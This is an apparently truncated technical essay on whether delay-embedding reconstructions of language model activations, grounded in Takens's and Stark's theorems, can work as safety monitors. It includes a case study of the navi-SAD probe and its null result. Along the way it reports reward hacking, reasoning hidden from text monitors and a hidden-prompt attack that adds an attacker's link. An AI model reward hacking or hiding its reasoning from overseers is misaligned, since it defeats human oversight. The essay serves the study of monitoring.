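# When delay-embedding reconstructions of language model activations can be trusted as safety monitors

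## What a delay-embedding monitor is and what it claims

A delay-embedding monitor records a single number from inside a language model at each step as the model runs, and treats a few successive numbers as the coordinates of a point. A whole answer then becomes a path through a space of a few dimensions, and the monitor raises an alarm when some feature of that path crosses a threshold. Physicists developed the technique around 1980 for systems they could measure in only one place, such as a turbulent fluid or a reacting chemical mixture. It relies on a theorem that Floris Takens proved in 1981, which shows that, under certain conditions, a record of one quantity over time is enough to recover the full state of the system. One of those conditions is that the system runs without outside input. A language model does not obviously meet this condition, because each step depends on the token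 it has just received.

### What there is to measure

A language model turns each token, which is a word or piece of a word, into a vector of a few thousand numbers. It passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer updates the vector at every position, using attention to mix in information from earlier positions and a separate computation on that position alone. The vector at one position after one layer is a hidden state. An activation is any number or vector that the model computes, including hidden states. After the last layer, the model turns the hidden state at the newest position into a probability for every possible next token. A selection rule then determines which token to add to the text. The rule may always take the most probable token (greedy decoding) or draw one at random. Repeating this process to produce more text is called generation.

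Generation therefore produces a time series, with one set of activations per token. Whoever designs the monitor chooses one number to extract from each set. This number is the observable, s(t) at token t. It could be the component of a hidden state along some chosen direction, or the score of a probe, a small classifier trained on activations to detect a property. The delay vector lists D values of the observable, spaced τ tokens apart:

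v(t) = (s(t), s(t − τ), …, s(t − (D − 1)τ))

With D = 3 and τ = 1, the delay vector holds the present value and the two before it. "Embedding" here is unrelated to a token embedding, the vector that represents a token.

Most monitors in use today read text. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before release, describes the usual arrangement: one frontier model reviews another's actions and the reasoning text in which that model plans them. In December 2026, AISI's *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reported that many of the properties that make an agent monitorable are weakening, some faster than the institute had anticipated. One test measured how hard a mathematics problem a model can solve without writing out any working. According to 凤凰网科技's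 *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the institute's work, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, compared with about 6 minutes for the best model tested earlier.

Reasoning that a model never writes out still has to pass through its activations, which is why a monitor might read them. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026), the company's account of its own work, reports probes that detect reward hacking (scoring well on a task by cheating) in real time. A probe can score each token separately, but a delay-embedding monitor also uses the order of the values it reads over time. The theory behind it concerns what information that order contains.

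### States, attractors and how to describe them

The state of a system is a description complete enough to determine the next state, given the system's rule and any outside input. The sequence of states is called a trajectory. A system is autonomous if its next state depends only on the present one, and driven if it also depends on outside input. After an initial transient, many systems stay within a bounded set of states called an attractor, which can be a point, a closed loop, or something much more intricate.

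Two numbers do most of the work in describing motion on an attractor. The Lyapunov exponent measures what happens to small differences. If two states start a tiny distance δ(0) apart, then after n steps their distance is roughly

δ(n) ≈ δ(0) · e^(λn)

where λ is the (largest) Lyapunov exponent. A negative λ means that nearby states converge. A positive λ means that they separate, and a system that does this while remaining bounded is chaotic. At λ = 0.1 per step, a small gap doubles about every seven steps.

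The correlation dimension describes how the attractor fills space. Take N points v(1), …, v(N) on it and compute the share of pairs that lie closer together than a distance r. This share is the correlation integral:

C(r) = (2 / N(N − 1)) · Σ Θ(r − |v(i) − v(j)|)

The sum runs over all pairs i < j, and Θ equals 1 when its argument is positive and 0 otherwise. For small r, C(r) grows as a power of r, and the exponent is the correlation dimension. Halving r cuts the share of close pairs to a half for points on a line, which has dimension 1, and to a quarter for points on a surface, which has dimension 2. The dimension of a chaotic attractor is often not a whole number.

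The theorems use a related quantity, the box-counting dimension. A set has dimension d if the number of boxes of side ε needed to cover it grows like ε^(−d) as ε shrinks. Sauer (2006), in *Attractor Reconstruction I*, illustrates this with the set left after removing the middle third of an interval, then the middle third of each remaining piece, and so on. After i rounds there are 2^i pieces of length 3^(−i), so the dimension is ln 2 / ln 3, or about 0.63. The correlation dimension gives more weight to regions the trajectory visits often, and it never exceeds the box-counting dimension.

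### Takens's theorem

A small example shows how a record of one variable can give back another. The Hénon map is a standard chaotic system with two variables:

x(n + 1) = 1 − a·x(n)² + y(n)

y(n + 1) = b·x(n)

The usual values are a = 1.4 and b = 0.3. Suppose an instrument records x but not y. A single reading doesn't determine the next one. From x = 0.5, the next value is 0.85 if y is 0.2, and 0.45 if y is −0.2. But the second equation, applied one step earlier, gives y(n) = b·x(n − 1), so the missing y is 0.3 times the previous reading of x. Starting from x = 0 and y = 0, the readings are 0, 1, −0.4, 1.076. From the last two, an observer can compute y = 0.3 × (−0.4) = −0.12, and then the next reading, which is about −0.741.

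The delay vector (x(n), x(n − 1)) is thus the state with one axis stretched. Plotting each reading against the one before it draws the Hénon attractor without any measurement of y. This works only if b is nonzero, which is also the condition for running the map backwards.

Takens proved a general version. As Robinson (2005) restates it, let the states form a compact manifold of dimension m (a smooth space, bounded and without missing edges, such as a sphere or the surface of a ring). Let φ be the rule that takes each state to the next, smooth and with a smooth inverse, and let h be a smooth observable. Then for a generic choice of φ and h, the map

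x → (h(x), h(φ(x)), h(φ²(x)), …, h(φ^(2m)(x)))

is an embedding: it is one-to-one, and smooth in both directions. Here φ² means two applications of the rule, and so on, so the list has 2m + 1 entries. Different states always give different delay vectors, and the delay vector determines everything that the state determines, including the future.

A delay embedding recovers the hidden state in unfamiliar coordinates. Cosma Shalizi's notebook page *State-Space Reconstruction* (2007) explains that the original coordinates cannot be recovered, because describing the hidden states in another smooth coordinate system would not change the observations. Distances and angles in the reconstruction therefore mean little by themselves. Periodic orbits, Lyapunov exponents and dimensions do not depend on the choice of coordinates, which is why physicists computed them from delay vectors.

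The embedding uses 2m + 1 numbers, although m are enough to label a point in m dimensions, because the map must also keep distinct points apart. Sauer sketches an argument for this that also covers sets with fractional dimension. A set of dimension d can be covered with about ε^(−d) boxes of side ε, which form about ε^(−2d) pairs. A randomly chosen map into n dimensions makes any given pair overlap with a probability of about ε^n. The expected number of collisions is therefore about ε^(n − 2d), which shrinks to zero with ε if n is greater than 2d.

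In 1991 Tim Sauer, James Yorke and Martin Casdagli turned this into a theorem about delay vectors. An attractor can be reconstructed if the number of delays is more than twice its box-counting dimension, however many dimensions the surrounding space has. For a system with thousands of variables that settles onto an attractor of dimension 2.1, five delays are enough. Anyone who hopes to follow a language model through a handful of numbers is relying on this version and assuming that the model has such an attractor. Fewer delays sometimes work. The Hénon attractor has a dimension of about 1.3, so three delays are enough by the theorem, but two were enough in practice.

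Delays of one observable are less independent than separate measurements would be, so the theorem needs extra conditions. In the simplest failure, which Sauer describes, a system goes round a closed loop in exactly the time τ, so every entry of the delay vector is the same number and the loop collapses onto a line segment. If the loop takes 2τ, at least one pair of opposite points must have the same delay vector. The theorem excludes such cases by requiring that the set of points with period p have dimension less than p/2, and that the linearised rule at each periodic orbit have distinct eigenvalues, so that it stretches different directions by different factors.

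"Generic" means that exceptions are rare among all possible systems and observables, but any particular one could still be an exception. For example, if a system has two parts that never influence each other and the observable depends on only one of them, no number of delays will recover the other part. A designer who picks an observable for convenience may choose an exception like this, and the theorem includes no test for it.

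All of this assumes an autonomous system and a perfect, infinitely long record. Mathematicians have also proved versions for driven systems, with different guarantees.

### A worked case: navi-SAD

Project Navi's *navi-SAD* (2026), "a dynamical systems probe for LLM inference," applies these ideas to an open model, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2. It does the measuring part of a monitor's job but does not yet raise alarms. Its documentation is unusually full for a project of this kind and includes the steps that went wrong.

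The observable comes from the model's attention heads. A head is one of several parallel attention units in a layer; Mistral-7B has 32 layers with 32 heads each, 1,024 in total. For the newest token, a head computes a query vector q and compares it with a key vector k(j) for each token j so far. It then outputs a weighted average of the corresponding value vectors u(j). In ordinary softmax attention the weight of token j is proportional to exp(q·k(j)/√d), where d is the length of the vectors. Linear attention is a cheaper alternative that Mistral does not use. Its weights are proportional to f(q)·f(k(j)), where f is a simple function that makes every entry positive. As Project Navi's *The SAD Instrument* describes, the software copies q, k and u out of the running model, computes both outputs from them, and records the cosine distance:

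s(t) = 1 − cos(softmax output, linear output)

The distance is 0 when the two outputs point the same way and grows as they diverge. Each head yields one such series per answer. Project Navi chose this comparison because linear attention can lose information that softmax attention keeps. In its example, queries that point in the same direction get identical weights whatever their length. (The function f in the instrument is ELU + 1, which equals z + 1 for positive z. Because of the added 1 it does not have this property exactly.)

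The raw series trends upward. In the pilot, the distance rose from about 0.24 to about 0.40 over an answer, for both correct and incorrect answers. Project Navi's *Closed Case Study* (2026) attributes the trend to the denominator of linear attention, which grows as the text gets longer. But dividing a vector by a positive number does not change its direction, so the denominator cannot fully explain the trend. A more likely cause is that linear attention spreads its weight more thinly as the text gets longer, while softmax attention stays concentrated. The project removes the trend by first-differencing, which replaces s(t) with s(t) − s(t − 1).

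It then reduces each differenced series to one number, the permutation entropy, which Christoph Bandt and Bernd Pompe introduced in 2002. Slide a window of D values along the series and note only the order of the values by size. With D = 3 there are 3! = 6 possible orders, such as "rising throughout" or "lowest, highest, middle". If p(π) is the share of windows with order π, the normalised permutation entropy is

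PE = −Σ p(π) ln p(π) / ln(D!)

with the sum over the orders that occur. It is 0 when a single order accounts for every window, and 1 when all six are equally common. Take the series 2, 5, 3, 4, 8, 1, 6. Its five windows show one order twice ("highest, lowest, middle") and three others once each, so PE = (0.4 × 0.916 + 3 × 0.2 × 1.609) / 1.792, or about 0.74.

Project Navi's *Takens' Embedding & Attractor Reconstruction* prefers permutation entropy to the correlation dimension because answers are only tens to hundreds of tokens long, while estimates of dimension need thousands of points. Small amounts of noise also change permutation entropy little, and rescaling the values does not change it at all. The project asks for at least two windows per possible order, or 12 windows for D = 3. However, it is hard to tell from a high value what produced it. The pilot's pooled figure was about 0.98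 for both correct and incorrect answers, and independent Gaussian random numbers, once differenced, give about 0.99.

For the pilot, Mistral answered 40 questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that people often get wrong. Three reviewers marked 28 answers correct, 9 incorrect and 3 ambiguous. The cosine distance, averaged over all heads, was about 0.30 and differed between correct and incorrect answers by a negligible 0.006. The permutation entropies of individual heads looked much more promising. In 338 of the 1,024 heads, the effect size (Cohen's d, the difference between the two group means divided by their common standard deviation) was above 0.5 in at least three variants of the analysis. Heads with higher entropy for correct answers outnumbered those with higher entropy for incorrect answers by 4.6 to 1.

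Chance could explain why a third of all heads met the criterion. With 28 answers in one group and 9 in the other, the standard error of Cohen's d is about 0.38, so a head with no real difference passes 0.5 in roughly one comparison out of five. Chance alone would therefore produce some 200 such heads, and the count swings widely because heads in the same model tend to move together. Project Navi's *Roadmap* (2026), from March, calls the figure "meaningless without a null distribution". The team then shuffled the labels to get one, and random labellings gave counts from 172 to 768, which put the original count at p = 0.25. A rerun on 400 questions, with 282 correct and 68 incorrect answers, found no head that met the criterion.

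In the larger sample, 83.4% of the differences were in the opposite direction, with higher entropy in the incorrect answers. This pattern disappeared (p = 0.96) when the team compared only answers of similar length. In April 2026 Project Navi ended this line of work and withdrew any claim that the instrument detects falsehood or error.

Nobody has confirmed or refuted the link to Takens's theorem. Project Navi writes, "We are not measuring a signal --- we are reconstructing an attractor," under a status line that reads "Theoretically motivated. Empirical validation planned". The checks the instrument has passed are engineering checks: it leaves the model's output unchanged, its recomputed softmax attention matches the model's own, and it does not leak memory. Project Navi's *Open Problems* (2026) concedes that the connection to attractor reconstruction is heuristic without an argument that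 the observable is generic.

The test that should settle the matter uses artificial text from hidden Markov models, random processes with unobserved states, for which one can calculate a fractal dimension exactly. The project will feed this text to Mistral and check whether permutation entropy rises with the known dimension, using windows of D values, for D from 3 to 7. The project requires two windows per possible order of those values, so a sequence of the planned length, about 256 tokens, supports D = 5 at most. Larger values of D would require pooling several sequences.

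### Three separate claims

Behind a monitor like this one stand three claims that are easy to run together:

1. The prediction claim: some feature of the delay vectors predicts bad behaviour.
2. The reconstruction claim: the delay vectors are a faithful image of the model's state, in the sense of Takens's theorem.
3. The attractor claim: that state moves on an attractor of low dimension, possibly a chaotic one.

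The prediction claim can hold even when the reconstruction and attractor claims are both false. If a model tends to give longer answers when it fabricates, any feature that drifts with answer length will flag fabrications at better than chance, regardless of geometry. A token counter would do as well, so it is worth trying first. Similarly, if a probe's score dips two tokens before a false statement, a window of three values will catch the dip even if thousands of other dimensions of the hidden state don't affect the score. That may be enough for someone who only wants an alarm.

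The settings of navi-SAD also limit what it can show about attractors. With D = 3, the Sauer, Yorke and Casdagli theorem covers only attractors with a dimension below 1.5, and no continuous map fits a smooth region of four or more dimensions into three without overlaps. Permutation entropy then sorts the delay vectors into six classes by the order of their values and discards all other information. If the pilot's result for 338 heads had been real, it would have been useful for detecting errors but would still have shown almost nothing about attractors.

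Even a perfect reconstruction on a low-dimensional attractor does not guarantee a useful alarm. Whether some behaviour is bad depends on facts outside the model's state. A model that tells a driver that a bridge is open goes through the same states on the day the bridge closes, even though the statement is then false. When the state does determine whether the behaviour is bad, the monitor's summary statistics can still discard that information. Dimension, Lyapunov exponent and permutation entropy are averages over a whole path, and an honest answer and a deceptive one may well have the same averages. Keeping the full delay vectors avoids this loss, but the monitor then needs labelled examples, which are usually scarce, to learn which regions are dangerous.

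Whether a reconstruction is faithful is also a separate question from what kind of attractor the system has. A system can sit on a simple loop while a badly chosen delay folds that loop onto a line segment, as in Sauer's example. Delay vectors can also faithfully track a state that just converges to a single point.

Each claim therefore needs its own evidence, and the failure of one does not count against the others. Project Navi correctly says that its null result on TruthfulQA is not evidence against the Takens framing, but the result does not support the framing either. Passing the planned test on artificial text would not establish the framing, because it would show only that permutation entropy rises and falls with the complexity of the input, not that different states always give different delay vectors.

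In an open model, an engineer can check the reconstruction claim more directly by saving every activation at every token and seeing whether delay vectors that lie close together come from activations that lie close together. Physicists seldom had this option, since the velocity field of a turbulent fluid, for example, is more or less unobservable. Project Navi also describes the model's internal state as "unobservable", although an open model's activations can be saved. It is less clear what to save, because a single hidden state does not determine the next one. The model also attends to everything earlier in the text and takes in a new token at each step.

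## Working out what drives the activations

Assessing a delay-embedding monitor starts with specifying the system's state, the rule that updates it, and any external input. For a language model, these depend on how it is run. The same weights form a driven system when the model reads a document and an autonomous one when it writes greedily from a prompt. In an ordinary transformer, though, the state has a simple description, which also determines what an engineer needs to save.

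### The text determines the activations

Let w(1), …, w(t) be the tokens so far. Before the first layer, the vector at position i depends only on the token w(i) and the number i. Attention in these models is causal, so each layer computes its vector at position i using only the previous layer's vectors at positions 1 to i. If the vectors entering a layer depend only on the tokens up to their own position, the vectors leaving it do too. By induction, every activation at position i is a fixed function of w(1), …, w(i), and adding a token doesn't change the earlier activations.

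Software uses this to save work. It stores the key and value vectors of every earlier token in a key-value cache and computes only the newest position. Pakniyat (2026), in *On the Multi-Index, Multi-Rate, and Multi-Phase Dynamics…*, proves that this cache is a complete state. If X(t) stands for all the keys and values up to token t, then

X(t + 1) = φ(X(t), w(t + 1))

where φ computes the new token's keys and values and appends them.

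The tokens alone determine X(t), which can be computed by starting from an empty cache and applying φ once per token. In *The Residual Stream Is All You Need*, Qasim, Zhang and colleagues (2026) removed the cache from six models of 135 million to 4 billion parameters and recomputed everything at each step. The output was identical over 30 tokens of greedy decoding. The test was short, but the result also follows from the architecture. An engineer can therefore save the token sequence, with the weights and settings, and recompute the activations later. The token numbers of a 500-token text take up about 2 kilobytes. The cache of one model in the study, Gemma 3-4B, takes up 136 kilobytes per token, or 68 megabytes for the same text.

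The activations also determine the text. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) prove in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that for almost all possible weights, different texts give different hidden states at the last position. In billions of comparisons on six models, they found no two texts with the same hidden state. Their algorithm recovers the exact text from one layer's hidden states by trying candidate tokens at each position until one reproduces the hidden state there. Different texts can still share a hidden state in some cases, for example when two tokens have identical embeddings or when the software rounds numbers coarsely.

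In principle, one hidden state and the next token together determine the next hidden state, because the first hidden state identifies the whole text so far. This is little help in practice, because two hidden states can be close together even when their texts continue very differently. In *Chaos in reason*, Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026) found that distances between single hidden states were noisy and tracked differences in meaning poorly, and concluded that one hidden vector does not adequately capture the state.

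Being one-to-one is too weak a standard for a reconstruction. Only finitely many texts exist up to a given length, and almost any projection of finitely many distinct points onto a line keeps them distinct. In exact arithmetic, a single reading s(t) would therefore usually identify the entire text, without any delays. A real 16-bit reading has at most 65,536 possible values, too few to identify the text. A useful reconstruction must also preserve nearness between states, and an engineer can check this against saved activations.

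### What a monitor gains from activations

Suppose a monitor already has the complete text and the model's weights. For any fact Y that an alarm might concern,

P(Y | text, activations) = P(Y | text)

The activations add no information beyond the text and the model, and neither does a delay vector built from them. Someone with the text could run the model and find whatever the monitor finds.

Activations can make information much easier to read, even when the prompt and weights already determine it. Similarly, the product of two large primes determines the primes, but finding them from the product is hard. When a model solves a mathematics problem without writing out any working, the prompt and weights determine every intermediate result. A text monitor would have to solve the problem itself to recover those results, whereas a probe may need only one multiplication per component of a hidden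 state.

*The Assistant Axis* (2026) describes an axis in activation space that runs from a model's average activation when it plays other characters to its average when it behaves as the default assistant. The experimenters combined 275 roles with 10 harmless questions to make 2,750 opening exchanges, then followed each with 440 harmful requests. The model's position on the axis during the opening exchange correlated with the later rate of harmful replies, at 0.39 to 0.52. But the axis lost information that was plain in the text. "Angel" and "demon" were about equally far from the assistant, although the demon gave more harmful replies. A fair test of an activation monitor therefore compares it with a text monitor that uses the same labelled examples and a similar amount of computing.

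Often a monitor does not have the complete text. In *Meanings and Feelings of Large Language Models*, Liu, Soatto and colleagues (2024) tried 100 different one-token system prompts (instructions the operator places before the conversation), hidden from the user. Up to 35% of them in GPT-2 and 20% in LLaMA-2-7B led to exactly the same visible text, although the activations differed. They also constructed a hidden prompt, made of a vector instead of a word, under which LLaMA-2-7B began with the same harmless answer as before and then added a link of the attacker's choosing. Activations would have distinguished the two prompts while the texts were still identical. An assessment should therefore list what the text monitor can read, including system prompts, hidden reasoning and tool results.

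### The driver in each setting

**Reading a fixed text.** Each w(t + 1) comes from the text, and the software ignores the model's predictions. The tokens influence the activations but not the reverse, so this is a skew product, which has its own embedding theorems. Replaying a finished conversation also counts as reading a fixed text, even if the model wrote half of it. The replay reproduces the original activations, apart from rounding.

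When the model samples freely, its own probabilities influence the next token, so the outside driver is the random draws rather than the tokens. In *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models*, Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024) use a standard trick to separate the draws from the model. At each step, the sampler draws a random number for every possible token from a fixed distribution (the Gumbel distribution). It adds each number to that token's logit, the score that the model computes before converting scores to probabilities, and picks the token with the largest sum. For example, two tokens with logits 2 and 1 have probabilities of 73% and 27%. If their draws are 0.1 and 1.5, the sums are 2.1 and 2.5, so the sampler picks the less likely token. Each token is chosen with exactly the probability that the model assigns to it.

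Since the text determines the activations, the text so far, S(t), can serve as the state. The update is S(t + 1) = Φ(S(t), g(t + 1)), where g(t + 1) stands for all the random draws at that step and is the only source of randomness. Another sampler, such as one that uses a single uniform random number per step, can produce the same probabilities, but two runs that share their draws may separate at a different rate. A Lyapunov exponent computed with shared draws therefore depends on both the model and the sampler.

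**Greedy decoding with a growing context.** The system is autonomous because it receives no outside input after the prompt. But its full state never recurs, because each step makes the text one token longer. In GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers and vectors of 768 numbers, each token adds 12 × 2 × 768 = 18,432 numbers to the cache. Even if the model repeats one sentence forever, the state after ten copies differs from the state after eleven, though the observable may look periodic. Takens's theorem assumes a bounded state space of fixed dimension, but here the dimension keeps growing.

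The system is also autonomous only if the arithmetic is repeatable. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) lists the weights, the prompt, the numerical environment and the decoding settings as what must stay fixed. Servers process requests in batches, and grouping the requests differently can change the rounding enough to reverse the ranking of two nearly tied tokens.

**Greedy decoding with a bounded window.** If the software keeps only the last K tokens and recomputes the activations from them, the sequence must eventually return to an earlier window, because there are finitely many strings of K tokens. From then on it repeats. For example, say the tokens are 0 and 1, the window holds three tokens, and the next token is 1 if the window's sum is odd and 0 otherwise. Starting from 100, the window goes to 001, 011, 110 and back to 100.

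Pakniyat proves the general result but goes too far in treating the repetitive loops of greedy text as a direct consequence. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and a window of 1,024, which allows about 10^4,814 strings. Finiteness guarantees a loop only within roughly that many steps, so it cannot explain one that appears after a few hundred. It does rule out chaos in the strict sense, because every path ends in a cycle.

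The argument also depends on what happens to tokens that leave the window. If the software drops their keys and values without recomputing the rest, the remaining entries still depend on them, so the state reflects more text than the window holds. If the system stores those tokens where the model can read them later, the number of states has no limit. *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (2024) studies this kind of decoding, where the text outgrows the window.

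Pakniyat describes generation as pausing when the model emits a tool call, after which the result arrives as a jump, with a block of outside tokens joining the context at once. User messages in a chat arrive the same way. But users read the replies before they write again, and tools act on the model's requests, so neither is an independent driver. To get a skew product, an analyst has to include the user and the tools in the state, or treat the finished transcript as a fixed text.

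A path through activation space may mainly reflect what the user has been writing about. In simulated chats, *The Assistant Axis* tried to predict each reply's position on the axis from a numerical summary of the user's latest message alone. The message accounted for 53% to 77% of the variance in position, but only 10% of the variance in how far the position had moved since the previous reply. Part of the link with position may come from the topic of the whole conversation, since the data mixed coding help with therapy-like talks and messages within one chat resemble each other.

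**Feeding continuous states back.** Recurrent models, such as state-space models, carry a vector of fixed size from token to token, but tokens or draws still drive them. Latent-reasoning models feed a hidden state back as the next input where an ordinary model would feed back a token. Soft Thinking instead feeds back the average of all token embeddings, weighted by their probabilities. An engineer can't rebuild these activations by replaying the visible transcript and has to rerun the feedback loop. Liu and colleagues prove that some models with continuous feedback have internal states that no observer can recover from the outputs.

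If the prompt is fixed and each step overwrites a single fed-back vector x, the loop becomes x(t + 1) = F(x(t)). Jones (2026) studies this system in *Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback*. For the smallest model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, x has 896 components. The system is autonomous, bounded and of fixed dimension, and it can have real cycles and real chaos. Jones notes that ordinary sampled generation with a growing context is a different system.

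| Setting | Driver | State | Feedback | Recurrence of the full state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading a fixed text | The text's tokens | Text read so far | None | Never, while the context grows |
| Sampling freely | Random draws | Text so far | Chosen token | Never with a growing context; at random times with a bounded window |
| Greedy, growing context | None after the prompt | Text so far | Chosen token | Never |
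| Greedy, bounded window | None after the prompt | Last K tokens | Chosen token | Eventually periodic, if the arithmetic is repeatable |
| Chat with users and tools | Outside messages and random draws | Text so far, plus the state of users and tools | Chosen token, and replies from users and tools | Never, while the context grows |
| Recurrent model | Tokens when reading, draws when sampling | Vector of fixed size | The vector, plus the chosen token when generating | Possible, not guaranteed |
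| Latent reasoning, growing context | None, if the loop uses no draws | Prompt and all vectors so far | Continuous vector | Never |
| Latent reasoning, fixed prompt and one vector | None | The vector | Continuous vector | Fixed point, cycle or chaos |

### Across tokens and across layers

All these cases follow the model from one token to the next at a fixed layer, which Jaca and colleagues call a horizontal trajectory. A vertical trajectory follows one token's hidden state through the layers during a single step. Both are sequences of vectors of the same size, so it is easy to apply the same software to either.

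Each layer has its own weights, so a vertical trajectory, which follows one token through the layers, goes through a different map at each step and has no attractor to settle on. Adding the layer number to the state would make the system formally autonomous, but the layer number only increases, so no state could recur. The trajectory is also very short. A 32-layer model gives 33 vectors per token, counting the input, and only 31 delay vectors with D = 3 and τ = 1. An analyst can still measure how much each layer amplifies a small disturbance, as Jaca and colleagues do, without making any claim about attractors.

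Recurrent-depth models are an exception because they run the same block of layers repeatedly on each token, so the map stays the same across those repetitions.

### Why a whole answer may be a transient

An answer may end long before the model could settle on an attractor. *Large Language Models as Markov Chains* (Zekri, Odonnat and colleagues, 2024) treats sampling with a window of K tokens as a Markov chain, a random process whose next state depends only on the present one. Its states are the possible strings of up to K tokens. Every string shorter than K tokens is transient, because the text only gets longer until the window is full. With a 100-token prompt and a 1,024-token window, a 500-token answer ends at 600 tokens, before the chain can revisit any state.

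Filling the window is not enough either. Zekri and colleagues bound how far the chain's probabilities after n steps can be from their long-run values:

difference ≤ (1 − 2ε)^(⌊n/K⌋ − 1), for n ≥ K

Here ⌊n/K⌋ is the number of complete windows generated, and ε is the smallest probability of getting from one full window to any other in K steps. Until n reaches 2K, the exponent is zero and the bound is 1, which rules out nothing. After that, ε is too small for the bound ever to become useful. The probabilities of all possible windows add up to 1, so for GPT-2 the smallest is at most about 10^−4,814.

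How quickly the chain settles depends heavily on temperature, the number that divides the logits before sampling (lower values favour the most likely tokens). In a toy model with two tokens and a window of three, the chain took about 300 steps to settle at temperature 1 and 30 at temperature 2. At 0.2 it had not settled after a million steps. Most real answers also end with a stop token, so they stop before the chain reaches its long-run behaviour.

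A single observable may settle much sooner than the full chain. For example, the share of readings above some threshold could be steady after a few sentences, and that might be enough for a monitor. The designer can check this by computing the statistic separately on the first and second halves of many answers. If the halves agree, that would support using the statistic, but it would not support calling the path an attractor.

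### Drift with position

Time averages such as dimensions and Lyapunov exponents make sense only if the series is stationary, meaning its statistics don't depend on when the recording starts. Activations often depend on position in the text, as the rising cosine distance did in the navi-SAD pilot. Song and Zhong (2023), in *Uncovering hidden geometry in Transformers via disentangling position and context*, measured this dependence by averaging the hidden states at each position over thousands of texts. The averages traced a smooth curve, often a spiral, that stayed within about a dozen of GPT-2's 768 dimensions. After subtracting the overall mean, the position component was 76% to 84% as large as the hidden states in GPT-2 and 7% to 21% as large in Llama 2.

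Such a curve is easy to mistake for low-dimensional dynamics. If s(t) rises steadily with a little noise, its delay vectors lie along a line, and the correlation dimension comes out near 1 at distances larger than the noise, whatever the text is about. When Song and Zhong fed random tokens to the model BLOOM, the low-dimensional position component remained, so it could not have come from the meaning of the text. To remove this component, a designer can subtract the average for each position, computed on other texts, before building delay vectors.

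That correction doesn't remove drift caused by content. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a probe on Gemma 3 27B to separate true from false answers, then replayed a conversation in which a model discusses its own consciousness. The probe still worked on general questions, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum, but its scores reversed on questions about the conversation's topic, so that false answers scored as more factual than true ones. A different model had written the script, so the token history was enough to cause the reversal. A threshold set on the opening turns could therefore have the wrong sign a few turns later for questions about the topic under discussion.

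## Choosing the embedding theorem that applies

Takens's theorem covers autonomous systems, but a language model reading a text is a driven one. Counting the driver as part of the state makes the combined system autonomous, but does not make the theorem apply. Stark (1999) explained why in *Delay Embeddings for Forced Systems. I. Deterministic Forcing* and proved two theorems to use instead. Later work extended them to random inputs and to inputs from a finite alphabet, the case closest to tokens.

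### Why driven systems are exceptions

Let x(t) be the state of the system and y(t) the state of the driver. A skew product has the form

x(t + 1) = f(x(t), y(t))

y(t + 1) = R(y(t))

The driver's rule R does not involve x. The observable reads the system alone, so s(t) = h(x(t)).

Takens's theorem holds only for generic choices, so it guarantees that some combination arbitrarily close to the given f, R and h gives an embedding. But in nearly all of the nearby combinations, x slightly influences y and the observable depends slightly on y. For a pendulum pushed by a motor, the nearby system that works might be one in which the pendulum disturbs the motor's timing and the sensor, unlike a real displacement sensor, picks up the motor's phase along with the pendulum's displacement.

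Every skew product could therefore be an exception to Takens's theorem without contradicting it. Similarly, a result that holds for almost every point in a plane can fail everywhere on a given line, because almost every point lies off that line. Stark proved that reconstruction is typical among skew products whose observables depend only on x, provided that the driver meets some conditions.

### Unknown and known drivers

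Both of Stark's theorems assume that the system's states form a compact manifold M of dimension m ≥ 1 and that the driver's states form a compact manifold N of dimension n. For each fixed driver state y, the map from x to f(x, y) must be smooth and have a smooth inverse. The map R must also be smooth and have a smooth inverse.

The unknown-driver theorem requires D ≥ 2(m + n) + 1 delays. It also requires the driver's cycles of fewer than 2D steps to be isolated from one another and have distinct eigenvalues. Under these conditions, for generic f and h, the delay vector embeds the pair (x, y), so it also recovers the driver's state, even though the observable doesn't depend directly on the driver.

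Amigó, Dale and colleagues (2025) note in *Generalized synchronization in the presence of dynamical noise and its detection* that, as a consequence, a smooth map takes the system's delay vectors to the driver's. So part of the shape a monitor plots may come from the driver.

The known-driver theorem requires only D ≥ 2m + 1 delays. For generic f and h, and for almost every driver state y, the map from x to the delay vector, which depends on y, is an embedding. Two different states can share a delay vector if their driver states differ, but anyone using the reconstruction knows y and can tell them apart. The condition on the driver is also weaker, requiring only that the closure of the set of its cycles of up to D steps have zero volume.

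Suppose a machine has three internal variables and a rotating wheel drives it, so m = 3 and n = 1. Without the wheel's angle, the theorem asks for 2(3 + 1) + 1 = 9 delays. With the angle, 2 × 3 + 1 = 7 are enough, and the next reading is a function of the angle and the last seven:

s(t + 7) = G(y(t), s(t), s(t + 1), …, s(t + 6))

The known-driver theorem needs fewer delays, but it allows exceptional driver states at which the reconstruction can fail. In one of Stark's examples, a point on a circle moves about half a turn at each step, with the exact amount depending on the driver. The observable is zero at two opposite points. When the next two moves are both exactly half a turn, starting at either of these points gives the readings 0, 0, 0, so the two starting points cannot be distinguished from the readings. Small changes to the system shift the driver state at which this happens but do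 not remove the failure. With 2(m + n) + 1 delays, the reconstruction works for every driver state.

The word "bundle" refers to different theorems in different papers. Stark reserves "bundle embedding" for the case where the driver is known, while Cliff, Prokopenko and Fitch (2016), in *Inferring Coupling of Distributed Dynamical Systems via Transfer Entropy*, use "bundle" for the theorem with 2(m + n) + 1 delays. Anyone who cites a delay count should check which theorem it comes from.

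The count also depends on what m measures. *Memory in Behavioral Models as Motion on a Slow Invariant Manifold* (Tufillaro, 2026) applies Stark's theorem to a transistor under a steady periodic signal. The circuit has many variables, but most settle extremely fast, leaving slow motion on a surface whose dimension equals the number of slow thermal and charge-trapping modes. Twice that number plus one delays are therefore enough, which is nine for three thermal modes and one trap. This small count depends on a gap of more than four orders of magnitude between the slow and fast rates, which Tufillaro checked in a simulation of the device.

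### When the sampling keeps time with the driver

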